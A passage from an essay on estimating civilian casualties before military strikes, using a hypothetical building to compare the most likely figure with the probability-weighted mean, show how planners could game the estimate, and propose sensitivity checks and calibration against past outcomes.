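A third worry is that users will pick the low end of the range. Someone who wants to strike the invented building can truthfully say that the most likely figure is 6. The force should therefore decide beforehand which figure counts for approval. The mean is better than the most likely figure because it includes the bad outcomes, but planners can still lower it by changing the probabilities. If they cut the chance of 24 casualties from 30 to 10 percent and the chance of 90 from 10 to 1 percent, the mean drops from 19.8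 to 8.6, which is under a limit of 10. It would help if the people who set the probabilities had no stake in the strike and didn't know the limit.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the 60, 30 and 10 percent are made up, and that printing them makes guesses look like measurements. But reporting only the 6 is also a guess about probabilities, since it gives the two worse outcomes no weight. Planners can at least show how much the mean depends on their guesses. With chances of 70, 25 and 5 percent, the mean is 14.7, and with 50, 30 and 20 percent it is 28.2. Both are above 10, so the commander can rely on that much without trusting any of the percentages. When reasonable guesses put the mean on both sides of the limit, planners should report that and leave out the mean.

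Planners' guesses can also improve if someone compares them with what happened. If planners give the worst case a 10 percent chance in each of 200 strikes, it should happen about 20 times. If it happens 50 times, they should give a figure closer to 25 percent the next time they would have said 10.
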